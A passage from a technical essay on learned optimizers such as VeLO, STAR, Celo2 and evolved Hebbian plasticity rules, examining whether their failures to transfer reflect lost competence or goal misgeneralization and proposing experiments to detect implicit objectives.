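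Raising the planned length worked best of the four methods, coming first in 49 per cent of the tasks. Extending a run from 8,000 steps to 20,000 in this way makes the fraction of training completed drop suddenly from 1 to 0.4, which never happened in meta-training. VeLO still coped well, and a single uninterrupted run of 20,000 steps beat the extended run in only 54 per cent of the tasks. VeLO could therefore still reduce the inner loss after the first run ended, provided that the planned length was correct. The naive method failed because VeLO depends on the planned length, which is a weakness in its competence and no sign of another aim.

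### Taking over a partly trained network

Completely resetting VeLO often made the loss jump and then recover slowly and only in part. The loss also jumped when VeLO took over from another optimizer. Metz and colleagues trained an image classifier with Adam for 8,000 steps and then with VeLO for 12,000. The loss rose sharply at the switch. It eventually fell below the loss from continuing with Adam, but it stayed above the loss VeLO reached in 12,000 steps from random weights.

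Every network in VeLO's meta-training started with random weights, which contain nothing worth preserving, so large early steps did no harm. The noisy quadratic shows why such steps make the loss jump when training starts from weights that are already trained. If we take the schedule that gives the lowest final loss and restart it from the weights it reached, the first large step brings back the noise that the small steps had removed, and the loss jumps from 0.084 to 0.55. After another 200 steps, the loss is down to 0.032.

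A rule that is good at reducing the final loss can still cause a jump like this, since it can remove the noise before the run ends. But the example doesn't explain VeLO's final result. On the noisy quadratic, a trained starting point leads to a lower final loss than the original one did, whereas VeLO ended up with a higher loss than it reached from random weights. This result limits VeLO's use for fine-tuning, where the purpose is to build on what a network has already learned.

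### An ant that stands still

None of VeLO's meta-training tasks involved reinforcement learning. Metz and colleagues used it to train a control network for the Ant, a simulated four-legged robot rewarded mainly for moving to the right. They tested it with gradients from PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and separately with gradient estimates from evolution strategies. With PPO gradients, the robot learned to walk but earned considerably less reward than when Adam trained it at default settings. With evolution strategies, the robot learned only to stand in place, whatever planned training length they gave VeLO. *Celo2* also reports that returns stagnated when VeLO was used with PPO on Atari games.

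VeLO probably struggles with reinforcement learning partly because the gradients are noisy. It also did poorly on benchmark tasks that used gradient estimates from evolution strategies, including tasks without reinforcement learning, even though some of its meta-training tasks used such estimates. Another possible reason is that VeLO uses the recent trend of the loss as a sign of progress. PPO keeps rebuilding its loss from new experience, so the loss can stay flat or rise while the agent improves. An optimizer that learned to slow down when the loss rises could then do so unnecessarily.

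The Ant experiment shows only that VeLO failed to find a better solution than standing still, which is a capability failure. If we only watched the result, we might infer that standing still was the Ant's behavioural objective, in Hubinger and colleagues' terms. But the Ant doesn't move at the start of training either, and Metz and colleagues describe standing still as a local minimum, where small changes to the network bring no improvement. A rule can get stuck there while following the intended loss. To show that VeLO is biased towards standing still, we would have to start it from a network that already walks and find that it consistently brings the Ant to a halt.

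### An independent test

Rezk and colleagues tested VeLO on four workloads from MLCommons, a benchmark suite for comparing training algorithms. Metz and colleagues had already run VeLO on an earlier version of the suite, in a test that differed in several ways. VeLO matched or beat the best of their Adam runs on five of six workloads. On the sixth, a graph network that predicts molecular properties, it was about average among the Adam runs.

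| | Metz and colleagues | Rezk and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Shared workloads | Photograph classifier (ResNet-50), molecules | Photograph classifier (ResNet-50), molecules |
| Other workloads | Vision transformer, translation, two speech recognizers | Reconstruction of MRI scans, prediction of clicks on adverts |
| Competitors | Adam only | Adam, two variants of Adam, two forms of momentum |
| Tuning of competitors | Best of 20 random settings | One default setting each |
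| Budget | Fixed number of steps | Fixed number of steps, and separately a fixed time |
| Main results | Loss curves | Final losses, and time to reach a target |

The next table compares VeLO's final losses after a fixed number of steps in the independent test with those of the best default optimizer for each workload and measure.

| Workload | Training loss, VeLO | Training loss, best default | Validation loss, VeLO | Validation loss, best default |
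|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks on adverts | 0.1229 | 0.1220 | 0.1240 | 0.1237 |
| MRI scans | 0.2804 | 0.2692 | 0.2851 | 0.2850 |
| Photographs | 0.1046 | 0.0470 | 1.5017 | 1.6345 |
| Molecules | 0.0153 | 0.0165 | 0.0522 | 0.0462 |

Within the time limit, Adam reached the training target on all four workloads, while VeLO reached it only on molecules. VeLO did better on validation data, reaching three of the four targets to Adam's one. Rezk and colleagues suggest that this was partly because VeLO fit the training data less closely, which can improve performance on new data when models overfit, as they did on several of these workloads. On photographs, another optimizer with tuned settings reached a validation loss of 1.12, far below VeLO's 1.50, so we shouldn't take VeLO's advantage over optimizers with default settings as evidence that it optimizes for generalization.

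The two tests gave conflicting results on both workloads they share. On photographs, VeLO matched the best Adam run in Metz and colleagues' test but had more than twice Adam's training loss in Rezk and colleagues' independent test. On molecules, it was mediocre in the first test but had the lowest training loss of any optimizer in the second. Tuning could explain the difference on molecules, because Metz and colleagues compared VeLO with 20 Adam settings, while Rezk and colleagues ran each optimizer with a single default. On photographs, weight decay may have mattered. It usually keeps the training loss higher, and Metz and colleagues used it in every Adam run, while Rezk and colleagues ran Adam without it. These explanations are tentative because the tests also used different versions of the benchmark.

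Rezk and colleagues also tested how much VeLO depends on the planned length of training. They set this length to either the full number of steps that would fit in the time limit or 75 per cent of that number. On molecules, VeLO reached the target of 75.9 per cent precision on the training data after 13,215 seconds with the full length, but never reached it with the shorter length, ending at 72.6 per cent. On adverts, VeLO reached the target only with the shorter length. This result is less convincing because the full length gave a slightly lower average final loss, and the differences were about as large as the variation between trials.

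Rezk and colleagues conclude that VeLO is sensitive to a setting, the planned length of training, and so is not free of tuning, contrary to what Metz and colleagues claimed. This is fair, but the default versions of Adam in the same test also needed a planned length for their learning rate schedule, which Rezk and colleagues set to 75 per cent of the benchmark's suggested number of steps. VeLO may also do worse on a test of time to a target because its loss drops late, even if it finishes with the same loss as a steadier optimizer.

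It is hard to say how unfamiliar these workloads were. Rezk and colleagues chose ones close to VeLO's meta-training, which had included residual networks, autoencoders and many simple networks of the kind that make up the other two models. But they attribute VeLO's weak results partly to poor generalization, and they say they don't know whether the gradients on these workloads resembled those in meta-training. The ReLU test showed that two networks of the same size can produce very different gradients. VeLO may have been less competent on these workloads, but slightly worse losses are too little evidence that it had a different objective.

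### Signs of a different aim

Of VeLO's failures, overfitting most resembles goal misgeneralization, because VeLO competently does something other than what most users would want. On the crystal task, VeLO reduced the training loss well, but the network did worse on new crystals than one trained with Adam. Metz and colleagues fixed this by clipping the gradients before VeLO received them, and VeLO then generalized better than Adam. The original failure was not goal misgeneralization, because VeLO was still minimizing the training loss, as its meta-objective had rewarded, and it would have had the same problem on familiar tasks prone to overfitting.

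VeLO's other failures look mostly like reduced competence, but the experiments were unlikely to reveal a different objective because they mainly measured losses and rewards. If VeLO were slightly biased toward certain weights, its loss would end up only a little higher than a competing optimizer's, which is also the result observed on the largest vision transformer.

The experiment in which VeLO took over from Adam could be adapted to look for such a preference. In the original experiment, VeLO's large early steps disrupt the network and would hide any weaker effect. VeLO should take smaller steps if we set its progress inputs to indicate that the run is nearly over. We could then start it from several good solutions found by Adam and record how the weights move. Movement in unrelated directions would suggest noise or instability. Steady movement towards a property named in advance, such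 as a particular weight norm, would be evidence of an implicit objective if the training loss rose at the same time.

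## Design changes that improve transfer

Most of VeLO's failures look like lost competence, but a loss curve rarely shows the cause. Fixing a failure can reveal more about why it happened. If limiting only the step sizes stabilizes a rule that diverges in long runs, the step sizes were probably at fault. Since 2022, several groups have redesigned learned optimizers so that meta-training can store less information in them, and some of the new rules transfer much further.

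### Keeping the updates stable

Harrison, Metz and Sohl-Dickstein (2022), in *A Closer Look at Learned Optimization*, worked out when a learned optimizer is stable on a noisy quadratic. Without noise, and with a single weight whose optimum is at zero, their model is

$$w_{t+1}=\big(1-(\alpha+P)\,h\big)\,w_t$$

where $h$ is the curvature, $P$ is the learned multiplier on the gradient, and $\alpha$ is the learning rate of an ordinary gradient step that people add by hand. The weight approaches the optimum if

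$$0<\alpha+P<\frac{2}{h}$$

Suppose that $h=1$ and that, on an unfamiliar task, the learned multiplier is slightly wrong, at $P=-0.05$. Without the added step, the weight's distance from the optimum grows by 5 per cent with each update, and after 1,000 updates it is about $10^{21}$ times the initial distance. With $\alpha=0.1$, the distance shrinks by 5 per cent with each update instead. When there are many weights, $P$ is a matrix and similar limits apply to its eigenvalues.

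The added step also reduces the margin below the upper limit. Plain gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.1 diverged in the valley that was 25 times as steep because the limit there is $2/25=0.08$. Dividing the update by the square root of the curvature $h$ raises the limit to $2/\sqrt{h}$, which is 0.4 in that valley. Adam does something similar by dividing by the typical size of the gradients.

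Harrison and colleagues applied these ideas to a learned optimizer with only 197 parameters, which handles each weight separately. They called the result STAR, and it differs from the original in three main ways:

- It adds a step from a combination of Adam and AggMo, a form of momentum with several timescales. The network scales this step by an exponential, so it can shrink the step but not reverse it.
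- It divides the network's own output by a running average of the gradient's size.
- During meta-training, strong weight decay on the network's parameters keeps its contribution small.

Separate control over the added step matters because step sizes usually need to fall during training. Without it, the network would have to cancel the added step with its own output, and any error would leave part of that step in place.

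After meta-training on runs of 2,000 steps, the original optimizer could train small image classifiers, but it diverged on longer runs. STAR stayed stable for almost a hundred times as many steps. After meta-training on a single small classifier of clothing images, STAR could also train a residual network, an LSTM language model, and a transformer with 175 times as many weights as the classifier. The original optimizer diverged on all of these. With suitable weight decay, STAR roughly matched tuned Adam.

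Both optimizers were meta-trained on the same task, so the narrow distribution alone did not cause the divergence. The original design also had to allow unstable steps. However, the stability analysis can't show whether a rule has a different objective. In the equation above, the learned part multiplies the gradient, so its contribution is zero at the optimum, and every stable rule converges there. STAR's actual network also takes each weight's value as input, so it could learn an update that stays nonzero when the gradient is zero. If we add gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.1 to the one-weight rule, the weight settles at 2.4 instead of 2, still short of the optimum at 3.

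### Step sizes for wider networks

A step that suits a narrow network can be far too large for a wide one. Suppose a unit computes $y=\sum_i w_ix_i$ from $n$ inputs, and each weight takes a step of size $\delta$ in the direction that raises $y$. The output then rises by

$$\delta\sum_{i=1}^{n}|x_i|$$

which grows in proportion to $n$ if the inputs keep the same typical size. A rule meta-trained on layers 128 units wide could therefore change the outputs 64 times as much at a width of 8,192.

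The maximal update parametrization, or μP, adjusts the initial weights and step sizes of different layers according to their width. Its original purpose was to let people tune a hand-designed optimizer on a small model and keep the same settings for a large one. *μLO* (Thérien, Joseph and colleagues, 2024) derives the corresponding adjustments for two learned optimizer designs. With the same meta-training compute, the adjusted optimizers transferred to wider networks substantially better than the unadjusted versions.

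The gain suggests that the ordinary versions failed on wide networks partly because of their step sizes. With μP, a person supplies the correction for width, so meta-training on narrow networks no longer has to find one. But μP might not correct a learned pull towards small weights. Such a pull acts much like regularization, and *Scaling laws for amplitude surrogates* (2026), a physics study that uses μP to choose learning rates, notes that regularization settings generally can't be carried over in this way from one network size to another.

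### Celo2: learning only the direction

VeLO controls its own step sizes and schedule. *Celo* (2025) cut the cost of meta-training to 24 GPU-hours but kept a learned schedule, which *Celo2* blames for its failure on large tasks. Celo2, published in February 2026, leaves both the step size and the schedule to the user. One update works as follows:

1. For each weight, a small network receives the gradient, several running averages, and the value of the weight. Celo2 divides each input by its typical size across the tensor. The network has two hidden layers of eight units and outputs one number.
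2. For a weight matrix, Celo2 arranges these numbers as a matrix and orthogonalizes it.
3. It divides the result by its root mean square, so that a typical entry has size 1.
4. It multiplies the result by the user's current learning rate and subtracts it from the weights. If the user has chosen weight decay, Celo2 applies that too.

Any matrix is a combination of separate directions, each with its own strength, and a few strong directions often dominate an update. Orthogonalization makes the strengths roughly equal. Celo2 first scales the whole matrix to length one and then uses a few matrix multiplications to change every strength $s$ according to

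$$s\leftarrow 3.4445\,s-4.7750\,s^3+2.0315\,s^5$$

After five repetitions, strengths of 0.995 and 0.1 become about 0.70 and 0.71, so a tenfold difference almost disappears. Muon applies the same procedure to ordinary momentum.

Celo2's steps don't depend on the overall scale of its network's outputs, and the network receives neither the loss nor any measure of progress through the run, so meta-training can't store an overall step size or a decay schedule in it. Unlike in VeLO, all tensors that the learned rule updates get steps of the same typical size. The steps also don't lengthen as the weights grow, which removes one possible cause of the runaway growth that a small weight penalty stopped in VeLO.

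Celo2 was meta-trained for 4.5 GPU-hours on four image datasets, in runs of 100 to 2,000 steps. It then trained a language model with 1.3 billion weights, about a million times larger than its meta-training tasks, and reached a lower loss than AdamW and VeLO. In 50,000-step runs on ImageNet, it reached VeLO's final validation loss in about half as many steps as VeLO. On three Atari games with PPO, it performed about as well as tuned AdamW, while VeLO stagnated.

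These results depended on tuning. Celo2 was run with seven learning rates, usually on a hand-designed schedule with warmup and cosine decay to zero. The language experiments also varied the strength of its weight decay. VeLO ran at its default settings and was given only the planned length of the run. Celo2's best learning rate fell from 0.000464 on a language model with 30 million weights to 0.00002 on one with 1.3 billion. The smaller model's best rate would have been about 23 times too large for the larger one, which is the kind of error a learned step size could make. In these experiments, AdamW rather than Celo2 updated some tensors, such as the word embeddings.

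### What made the difference in Celo2

*Celo2* tests several parts of the design separately on the 30-million-weight language model. These tests use Celo2-base, a simpler version that has no orthogonalization and applies the learned rule to every tensor. The researchers tuned the learning rate for each variant.

| Version of Celo2-base | Validation loss |
|---|---|
| Standard | 3.812 |
| Network also outputs a magnitude | 3.900 |
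| No output normalization | 3.961 |
| Output normalization added only after meta-training | 3.992 |
| No rescaling of weights in meta-training | 4.417 |

Normalization probably helped by changing which rules the outer loop selected. Adding it after meta-training didn't help, as it should have if the benefit came only from correcting the step size in use. With normalization, the overall size of the network's output has no effect, so rules can score well only by choosing better directions and better relative step sizes within each tensor.

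Rescaling the weights made an even larger difference. The outer loop multiplied the optimizee's weights by a random constant between 0.001 and 1,000, as in VeLO's meta-training, so the same rule had to work over a millionfold range of effective step sizes. This changes the meta-training distribution to make the rule less likely to rely on one scale, whereas normalization restricts the rule directly.

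The learned part of Celo2 may contribute little to its final result. On a language model with 124 million weights, one variant of Celo2 differed from Muon only in orthogonalizing the learned network's output instead of momentum. The final losses were 3.35588 for Celo2 and 3.35636 for Muon, so nearly all of Celo2's final performance on this task came from a design that works almost as well without a learned network. Celo2 had the lower loss for most of the run, so the learned directions may have helped earlier. Celo2-base also trained this model without diverging, so orthogonalization isn't essential for stability.

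### Combining past gradients

In October 2026, Choi, Maulana and Jung (2026), in *Lightweight and Versatile Learned Optimization by Recombination of Gradient History*, restricted the learned rule in another way. Their optimizer divides the weights into groups of at most 256 and stores averages of each group's past gradients. In meta-training there were six averages, covering the latest gradient, the two before it, the four before those, and so on, up to 63 steps in total. A network with about 37,000 parameters then chooses how to combine them:

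$$\Delta w=-s\sum_h a_h\,S_h,\qquad a_h\ge 0,\qquad \sum_h a_h=1$$

Here $S_h$ is a stored average, $a_h$ is its share, and $s$ is an overall gain.

This form rules out a constant pull like the one in the one-weight rule. If the weights came to rest and the gradients had no noise, every stored average would eventually equal the current gradient $g$ and the update would be $-s\,g$, whatever shares the network chose. Since $s$ is always positive, the weights can remain at rest only where $g=0$. The network can still affect the path to such a point, and possibly which one the weights reach.

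The gain also has little room to store a schedule. The network computes it as

$$s=2\,\sigma\big(z_0+0.5\tanh q\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, $z_0$ is fixed after meta-training, and $q$ varies during the run. The largest possible gain is always less than 2.72 times the smallest. However, this optimizer doesn't normalize its gradients as Celo2 does. If we multiply the loss by ten, a steady gradient becomes ten times larger, and the gain can't fall enough to cancel the change.

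Choi and colleagues meta-trained the optimizer on four tiny classifiers, in runs of 160 steps, and then used it for 100,000 steps on BERT-Tiny, a small language model that fills in missing words. It remained stable, even when they lengthened the text passages after 90,000 steps. They had extended the stored history to cover the whole run, but the optimizer was also stable with the original 63-step history, so its stability didn't depend on the extension.

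The evidence that the learned optimizer beats Adam is weaker. Its best validation loss was 3.463, compared with 3.810 for Adam, but in that run Adam still updated the embeddings and the output layer. When the learned optimizer updated everything, its loss was 3.889, slightly worse than Adam's 3.815 in the paired run. Swapping which tensors each optimizer updated gave 3.484, nearly as good as the best result, so the advantage doesn't come from the learned rule suiting one particular set of tensors better. The experiment doesn't explain why mixing the two helps. With the 63-step history, the mixed version reached 3.824, no better than Adam.

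All the baselines also used fixed default settings. A decaying learning rate reduces noise, as averaging over a long history does, so Adam with a tuned, decaying learning rate might have matched the learned optimizer. The learned optimizer's gain starts at 1, while plain gradient descent used a learning rate of 0.01, which may explain much of that baseline's poor performance.

Meta-training used at most 64 Adam updates with a learning rate of 0.001, so each of the network's parameters could move by only about 0.06 from its starting value. The rule may therefore be stable more because of its form than because of anything it learned. Choi and colleagues don't report results for a version that gives every stored average an equal share, which would help separate these two explanations.

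### Broader meta-training

The alternative to restricting a rule is to meta-train it on more of the conditions it will face. VeLO is the largest attempt, and *Celo2* estimates that its meta-training took about ten times as much compute as training GPT-3. Unlike Celo2, VeLO works on many small tasks without a tuned learning rate. But Celo2 and STAR generalized much further beyond their meta-training tasks, with a tiny fraction of the compute.

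Transfer also appeared to improve with the scale of the meta-training task in *Meta-learning Optimizers for Communication-Efficient Learning* (2023). The paper studies learned rules for training one network across several machines that combine their results only occasionally. Rules meta-trained on ImageNet could train a residual network with 50 times as many weights as the one used in meta-training, and they also worked on a vision transformer and a language model.

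*Practical tradeoffs between memory, compute, and performance in learned optimizers* (2022) compares several designs after meta-training on one of two small image tasks. Transfer was generally poor, and it depended more on the details of meta-training than on the design. Hand-designed optimizers could also do badly on one task when their settings were tuned on another.

Huang and colleagues kept Celo2's architecture and tiny image tasks but changed which parts of a run they used for meta-training. After each run, they saved the state with the lowest loss, just before progress stalled or reversed, and started many later runs from such states. This made meta-training unstable, so they also rewarded the learned rule for imitating the direction and size of a hand-designed optimizer's steps, reducing that reward to zero by the end. The resulting optimizer beat the original Celo2 on large image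 and language tasks. Starting from saved states improved long runs beyond what imitation achieved, which supports the idea that ordinary meta-training includes too few late steps.

A comparison of rules for reinforcement learning again suggests that constraints improve transfer. Goldie and colleagues evolved neural-network rules on a simulated ant or a set of simple Atari-like games, and also had a language model, o3-mini, propose rules in code, starting from a hand-designed one. In three of four comparisons, the language model's rules earned the highest rewards in unfamiliar environments. Its replacement for part of PPO stayed close to the original formula, and did worst in the familiar environments but best in the unfamiliar ones. Its best alternative to the recurrent version of OPEN was very similar to Adam. The approach failed badly for the feed-forward version of OPEN, probably because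 that version has so many inputs. The proposed optimizers also benefited from learning rates that people had tuned separately for each environment, so part of their success again came from leaving the step size to the user.

### Which failures these repairs can fix

An engineer could leave the learned rule unchanged and add a guard. A simple guard tries both the learned step and a hand-designed step, then keeps whichever gives the lower loss. This can stop the learned rule from diverging, provided the hand-designed step is safe.

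We can test a guard and the other repairs on two earlier examples. In one, the failure of competence, gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.1 diverges in the steep valley. In the other, the one-weight rule competently moves the weight to the wrong place. The optimum is at 3 in both, and the table shows where the weight ends up.

| Repair | Steep valley | Pull towards zero |
|---|---|---|
| None | Diverges | 2 |
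| Add gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.1 | Diverges faster | 2.4 |
| Normalize the output and let the user shrink the steps | 3 | 2 |
| Guard that can fall back on a learning rate of 0.01 | 3 | 3 |

Normalization fixes the problem in the steep valley because the steps no longer grow with the gradient. It doesn't remove the pull towards 2, because the one-weight rule still moves the weight that way from either side. The user's schedule then lets the weight settle closer to 2.

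The guard fixes both, but only because its measure of success is reliable. If the outer loop had selected the pull because it improved validation loss, a guard that compared training losses would remove something the designers wanted. A guard can also reintroduce short-horizon bias. On the noisy quadratic, the schedule with the best final loss takes large steps until near the end. A guard that compared the expected loss after each step with the expected loss under a constant learning rate of 0.1 would reject every large step, and the run would end with a loss of 1.37 instead of 0.084.

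Normalization and user-controlled step sizes have the strongest record on large networks, and they remove assumptions about scale and time. Their success suggests that many earlier rules failed because they had stored step sizes or schedules that suited only their meta-training tasks. These were mostly capability failures, and fixing them is weak evidence about whether the rules are also biased toward certain weights, because a normalized rule could carry such a bias to a much larger model and remain stable.

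Celo2's network still receives the value of each weight, so it could have learned to pull weights towards zero. Its low losses suggest that any such pull does little harm on the tasks tested, but the weight decay in those runs would make the pull hard to notice. A better test would be to repeat the experiment on the loss $\tfrac12(x-y)^2$ using Celo2-base without weight decay. The gradient is small near the line $x=y$, and normalization would scale up whatever else the network produced, so even a weak pull could show up as a steady drift towards $(0,0)$.

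## Update rules that receive no loss or reward

Celo2 and the other redesigned optimizers still receive gradients, so users can redirect them by changing the inner loss. Some learned rules receive neither a loss nor a reward and change weights using only the activity inside the network. People's goals affect these rules only through the outer loop. Such rules have produced useful image features and made simulated robots walk.

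### Image features without labels

Metz, Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2018), in *Meta-Learning Update Rules for Unsupervised Representation Learning*, trained a rule that prepares an optimizee for classification without labels. The rule first trains the optimizee on unlabelled images. A simple classifier should then be able to learn categories from the optimizee's top-layer activity on a few labelled examples.

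People usually approach this problem by choosing a substitute loss, such as how well a network can reconstruct an image after compressing it, and hoping that useful features emerge. Metz and colleagues showed that this can fail. They trained a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and regenerate images, on small photographs and tested how well a classifier could use its features as training went on. The autoencoder's loss kept improving, but the classifier's accuracy eventually fell sharply, so the loss had become a poor measure of how useful the features were.

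The learned rule has no such loss. Every neuron in the optimizee has a copy of one small network, and all the copies share the same parameters $\theta$. Each copy receives its neuron's activity before and after the ReLU, a signal from the layer above, and the weights that carry this signal back. From these it computes a list of numbers $h$, which determines both the signal that the neuron passes to the layer below and the weight changes:

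$$\Delta W_{ij}=f(h_i,\,h_j,\,W_{ij})$$

Here neuron $j$ sends its activity to neuron $i$ through the weight $W_{ij}$. This resembles backpropagation, except that the copies generate every signal themselves instead of starting from the slope of a loss at the top layer. The backward signals also travel through separate weights from the forward ones. The full rule uses some information from other neurons to make the neurons' activities less alike, so it isn't strictly local.

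The outer loop scores the network by how useful its features are. It takes the top-layer activities $x_a$ for a few labelled images, fits a linear regression that predicts their labels $y_a$, and tests this regression on other labelled images:

$$\hat v=\arg\min_v\big(\lVert y_a-v^\top x_a\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert v\rVert^2\big),\qquad \text{score}=d\big(y_b,\;\hat v^\top x_b\big)$$

The constant $\lambda$ keeps the regression coefficients $v$ small, and $d$ is the cosine distance between the correct labels and the predictions. The outer loop adds up these scores over the inner run and improves $\theta$ by truncated backpropagation. The labels therefore affect $\theta$, but the rule never receives them while it trains a network.

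Metz and colleagues meta-trained the rule on photographs and on images of letters, all at most 16 pixels wide, using networks with two to five layers of 64 to 512 units. They shuffled the positions of the pixels before each run, so the rule could learn which pixels were related only from how they varied together.

The rule transferred well to other images. With ten labelled examples per class, its features for handwritten digits and clothing worked better than the autoencoder's, and better than a network trained directly on the labelled examples. It also worked on networks with 11 layers and with 10,000 units per layer.

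Andrychowicz and colleagues' optimizer had failed when ReLU units replaced sigmoid units. Metz and colleagues' rule had trained only ReLU networks, yet it improved on random weights with every other activation function they tried. With a step function, which jumps between two values, it doubled the performance of a random network. The slope of a step function is zero almost everywhere, so gradient descent would have had no usable gradient.

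### From images to text

Metz and colleagues then tested the rule on telling positive film reviews from negative ones, with each review represented by its use of 1,000 words. After 30 hours of meta-training, the rule improved on random initial weights by almost 10 per cent. After 200 hours, it performed poorly on the reviews, although it was still improving on unfamiliar image datasets. Metz and colleagues say the rule "meta-overfits" to images. Its performance on text was low in absolute terms even at 30 hours, but they knew of no earlier learned rule that had transferred from images to text.

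The decline could be a loss of competence. Most reviews use only a few of the 1,000 words, so the inputs are mostly zeros, and a rule tuned to the smoother statistics of images might no longer do anything coherent with them. Alternatively, the rule might still find structure in the reviews, such as film genre, that doesn't separate praise from criticism.

Accuracy on positive and negative reviews can't distinguish these explanations. We could test the second one by choosing genre labels in advance and checking whether a classifier predicts them better from the 200-hour features than from the 30-hour features. The rule receives neither genre nor opinion labels, so it would produce the same features whichever way someone wanted to sort the reviews.

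### Four coefficients and a learning rate

Many researchers who evolve controllers for robots use a simpler rule, known as the ABCD rule. It changes the weight $w$ between two neurons according to

$$\Delta w=\eta\,(A\,x\,y+B\,x+C\,y+D)$$

where $x$ is the activity of the presynaptic neuron, which sends the signal, and $y$ is the activity of the postsynaptic neuron, which receives it.

- $A$ multiplies the product of the two activities, as in Hebb's rule. If $A$ is positive, the weight rises when both activities have the same sign and falls when they have opposite signs. A negative $A$ does the reverse.
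- $B$ multiplies the sender's activity alone.
- $C$ multiplies the receiver's activity alone.
- $D$ changes the weight by the same amount at every step, whatever the neurons do.
- $\eta$ is the learning rate of this connection.

Suppose $A=1$, $B=-0.4$, $C=0.5$, $D=0.2$ and $\eta=0.05$, and that the activities are $x=0.5$ and $y=-0.8$. The four terms are −0.4, −0.2, −0.4 and 0.2, which add up to −0.8. The weight therefore changes by −0.04, for example from 0.10 to 0.06.

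If both neurons are silent, only $D$ changes the weight, which rises by 0.01 per step, or by 10 over 1,000 steps. Unlike Oja's rule, the ABCD rule has no term that shrinks large weights. To prevent runaway growth, Dittrich, van Diggelen and Floreano divide all the weights in a layer by their largest absolute value after each update (*Hebbian Attractor Networks for Robot Locomotion*, 2026).

Although the rule receives no loss, its coefficients can encode one. If we set $A=-1$, $B=0.5$ and $C=D=0$, the rule becomes

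$$\Delta w=\eta\,x\,(0.5-y)$$

This rule is gradient descent on $\tfrac12(y-0.5)^2$ for a neuron whose output is the weighted sum of its inputs, if all its incoming connections use the same coefficients. With a single input held at 1, the weight settles at 0.5, and with the input held at 2, it settles at 0.25. The output is 0.5 in both cases, so the rule adapts the weight to the input, but the target output is fixed. A user who needed an output of −0.5 would have to change $B$.

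The coefficients can also store the weights themselves. Suppose only $D$ is nonzero and a layer has two connections, with $\eta D$ equal to 0.1 for the first and −0.05 for the second. If the weights start at 0.05 and 0.08, the first update followed by the division gives 1 and 0.2. Each later step reduces the second weight's remaining distance from −0.5 by about 9 per cent, and after 50 more steps the weight is −0.494. Almost any other starting weights would lead to the same result, whatever the inputs. The rule therefore only loads a fixed network that the outer loop has stored in $D$, although it looks like learning that starts from random weights.

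### Driving and walking from random weights

Evolving plasticity rules instead of weights is an old idea in robotics. *Evolution of Adaptation Rules*, a project description from EPFL, gives one reason for doing so. When evolution sets the weights directly, it can exploit trivial regularities of the training environment, such as the ratio between the lengths of two walls, and the robot may fail when those regularities change. The project therefore encoded Hebbian rules in the robot's artificial genes. An early version by Floreano and Urzelai used networks of 12 neurons and a choice of four rules.

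*Meta-Learning through Hebbian Plasticity in Random Networks* (Najarro and Risi, 2020) applied the approach to much larger networks and gave every synapse its own ABCD rule. Its controller for a simulated four-legged robot has 12,288 synapses, so evolution strategies adjusted 61,440 coefficients. Each episode starts with random weights between −0.1 and 0.1, which the rules change at every step. Evolution scores the robot by how far it walks along a fixed axis in 1,000 steps, but the robot never receives this score.

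They also evolved a controller that uses images of a randomly generated track to drive a car around it. The layers that process the images keep fixed weights during an episode, while the remaining 91,328 weights are plastic. Over 100 drives, the best Hebbian controller scored 872 ± 11, compared with 711 ± 16 for the best controller with directly evolved weights. PPO scored about the same as the Hebbian controller, at 865 ± 159.

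Najarro and Risi evolved controllers for the walking robot using the standard body and one with a damaged right front leg, then tested them on a body with a damaged left front leg. The table gives the average distance walked.

| Body | Used in evolution | Hebbian | Fixed weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Yes | 1051 ± 113 | 1604 ± 171 |
| Damaged right front leg | Yes | 1019 ± 116 | 1431 ± 54 |
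| Damaged left front leg | No | 452 ± 95 | 68 ± 56 |

The Hebbian robot was slower on the familiar bodies but walked much further on the unfamiliar one. However, these are the best robots from a single evolutionary run. Performance on the unfamiliar body varied greatly between Hebbian controllers, and Najarro and Risi couldn't explain why some generalized and others didn't. An evolved Hebbian rule can therefore cope with an unfamiliar injury, but won't necessarily do so.

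They also disturbed the robot while it walked. When they set a third of its weights to zero, the rules restored working weights within a few steps. When they held all its motor outputs at their maximum for 100 steps, it resumed walking about 50 steps after the disturbance ended. This satisfies part of the test for an implicit objective, because the rules keep bringing the weights back to values that produce walking. But a rule that loaded stored weights would also recover, so recovery doesn't show that the rules find new solutions.

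The unfamiliar leg injury is better evidence for adaptation, because fixed weights mostly failed there. The activity that reaches the synapses depends on how the body moves, so the rules can respond to an injury without receiving any measure of the robot's performance.

### If only the reward changes

Suppose that we keep the robot and its surroundings the same but start rewarding something else. Let $w_t$ be the robot's weights at step $t$, $s_t$ the physical state of the robot and its surroundings, $\xi_t$ any random events, and $h$ the evolved coefficients. Then:

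1. The next weights and the next state are given by $(w_{t+1},s_{t+1})=F(w_t,s_t,\xi_t;h)$, where $F$ doesn't contain the reward.
2. By induction, two robots that start with the same weights in the same state, and meet the same random events, do exactly the same thing at every step, whatever their rewards.

The argument assumes that the reward doesn't reach the robot indirectly. It would fail if the camera image displayed the current score, or if low rewards ended the episode early. It also assumes that nobody runs the outer loop again with the new reward, since that would change $h$. Palm, Najarro and Risi (2020) acknowledge the same limitation in *Testing the Genomic Bottleneck Hypothesis in Hebbian Meta-Learning*, where the agents can't adapt to a new reward function during their lifetime because they never observe the reward.

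Whatever objective such a robot has is therefore fixed in its coefficients. If we rewarded the standard robot for walking the opposite way along the axis, it would still walk in the old direction, and its average score would change from 1,051 to −1,051. By contrast, if we reversed the inner loss for VeLO, it would receive different gradients and its updates would change.

Walking competently in the wrong direction fits the definition of goal misgeneralization. But the robot couldn't have done anything else, so the experiment wouldn't show which objective the coefficients encode. The rules might keep the robot moving along the original axis, move it forwards relative to its own body, or maintain a particular gait. To distinguish these, we could keep the reward the same and start the robot facing the other way. It would appear to be aiming along the original axis only if it turned round instead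 of walking off in its new direction.

The original reward isn't enough to identify a rule's implicit objective either. *Discovering Heterogeneous Synaptic Plasticity Rules via Large-Scale Neural Evolution* (Ye et al., 2026) found families of successful plasticity rules that had very different formulas but led to similar behaviour. Such rules may behave differently under new conditions.

One way to make a rule respond to reward is to include the reward in its updates. For example, *Why Evolve When You Can Adapt?* (2025) uses a robot's measured fitness as feedback for its Hebbian updates, so the proof doesn't apply to that robot.

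### Do fewer rules force more learning?

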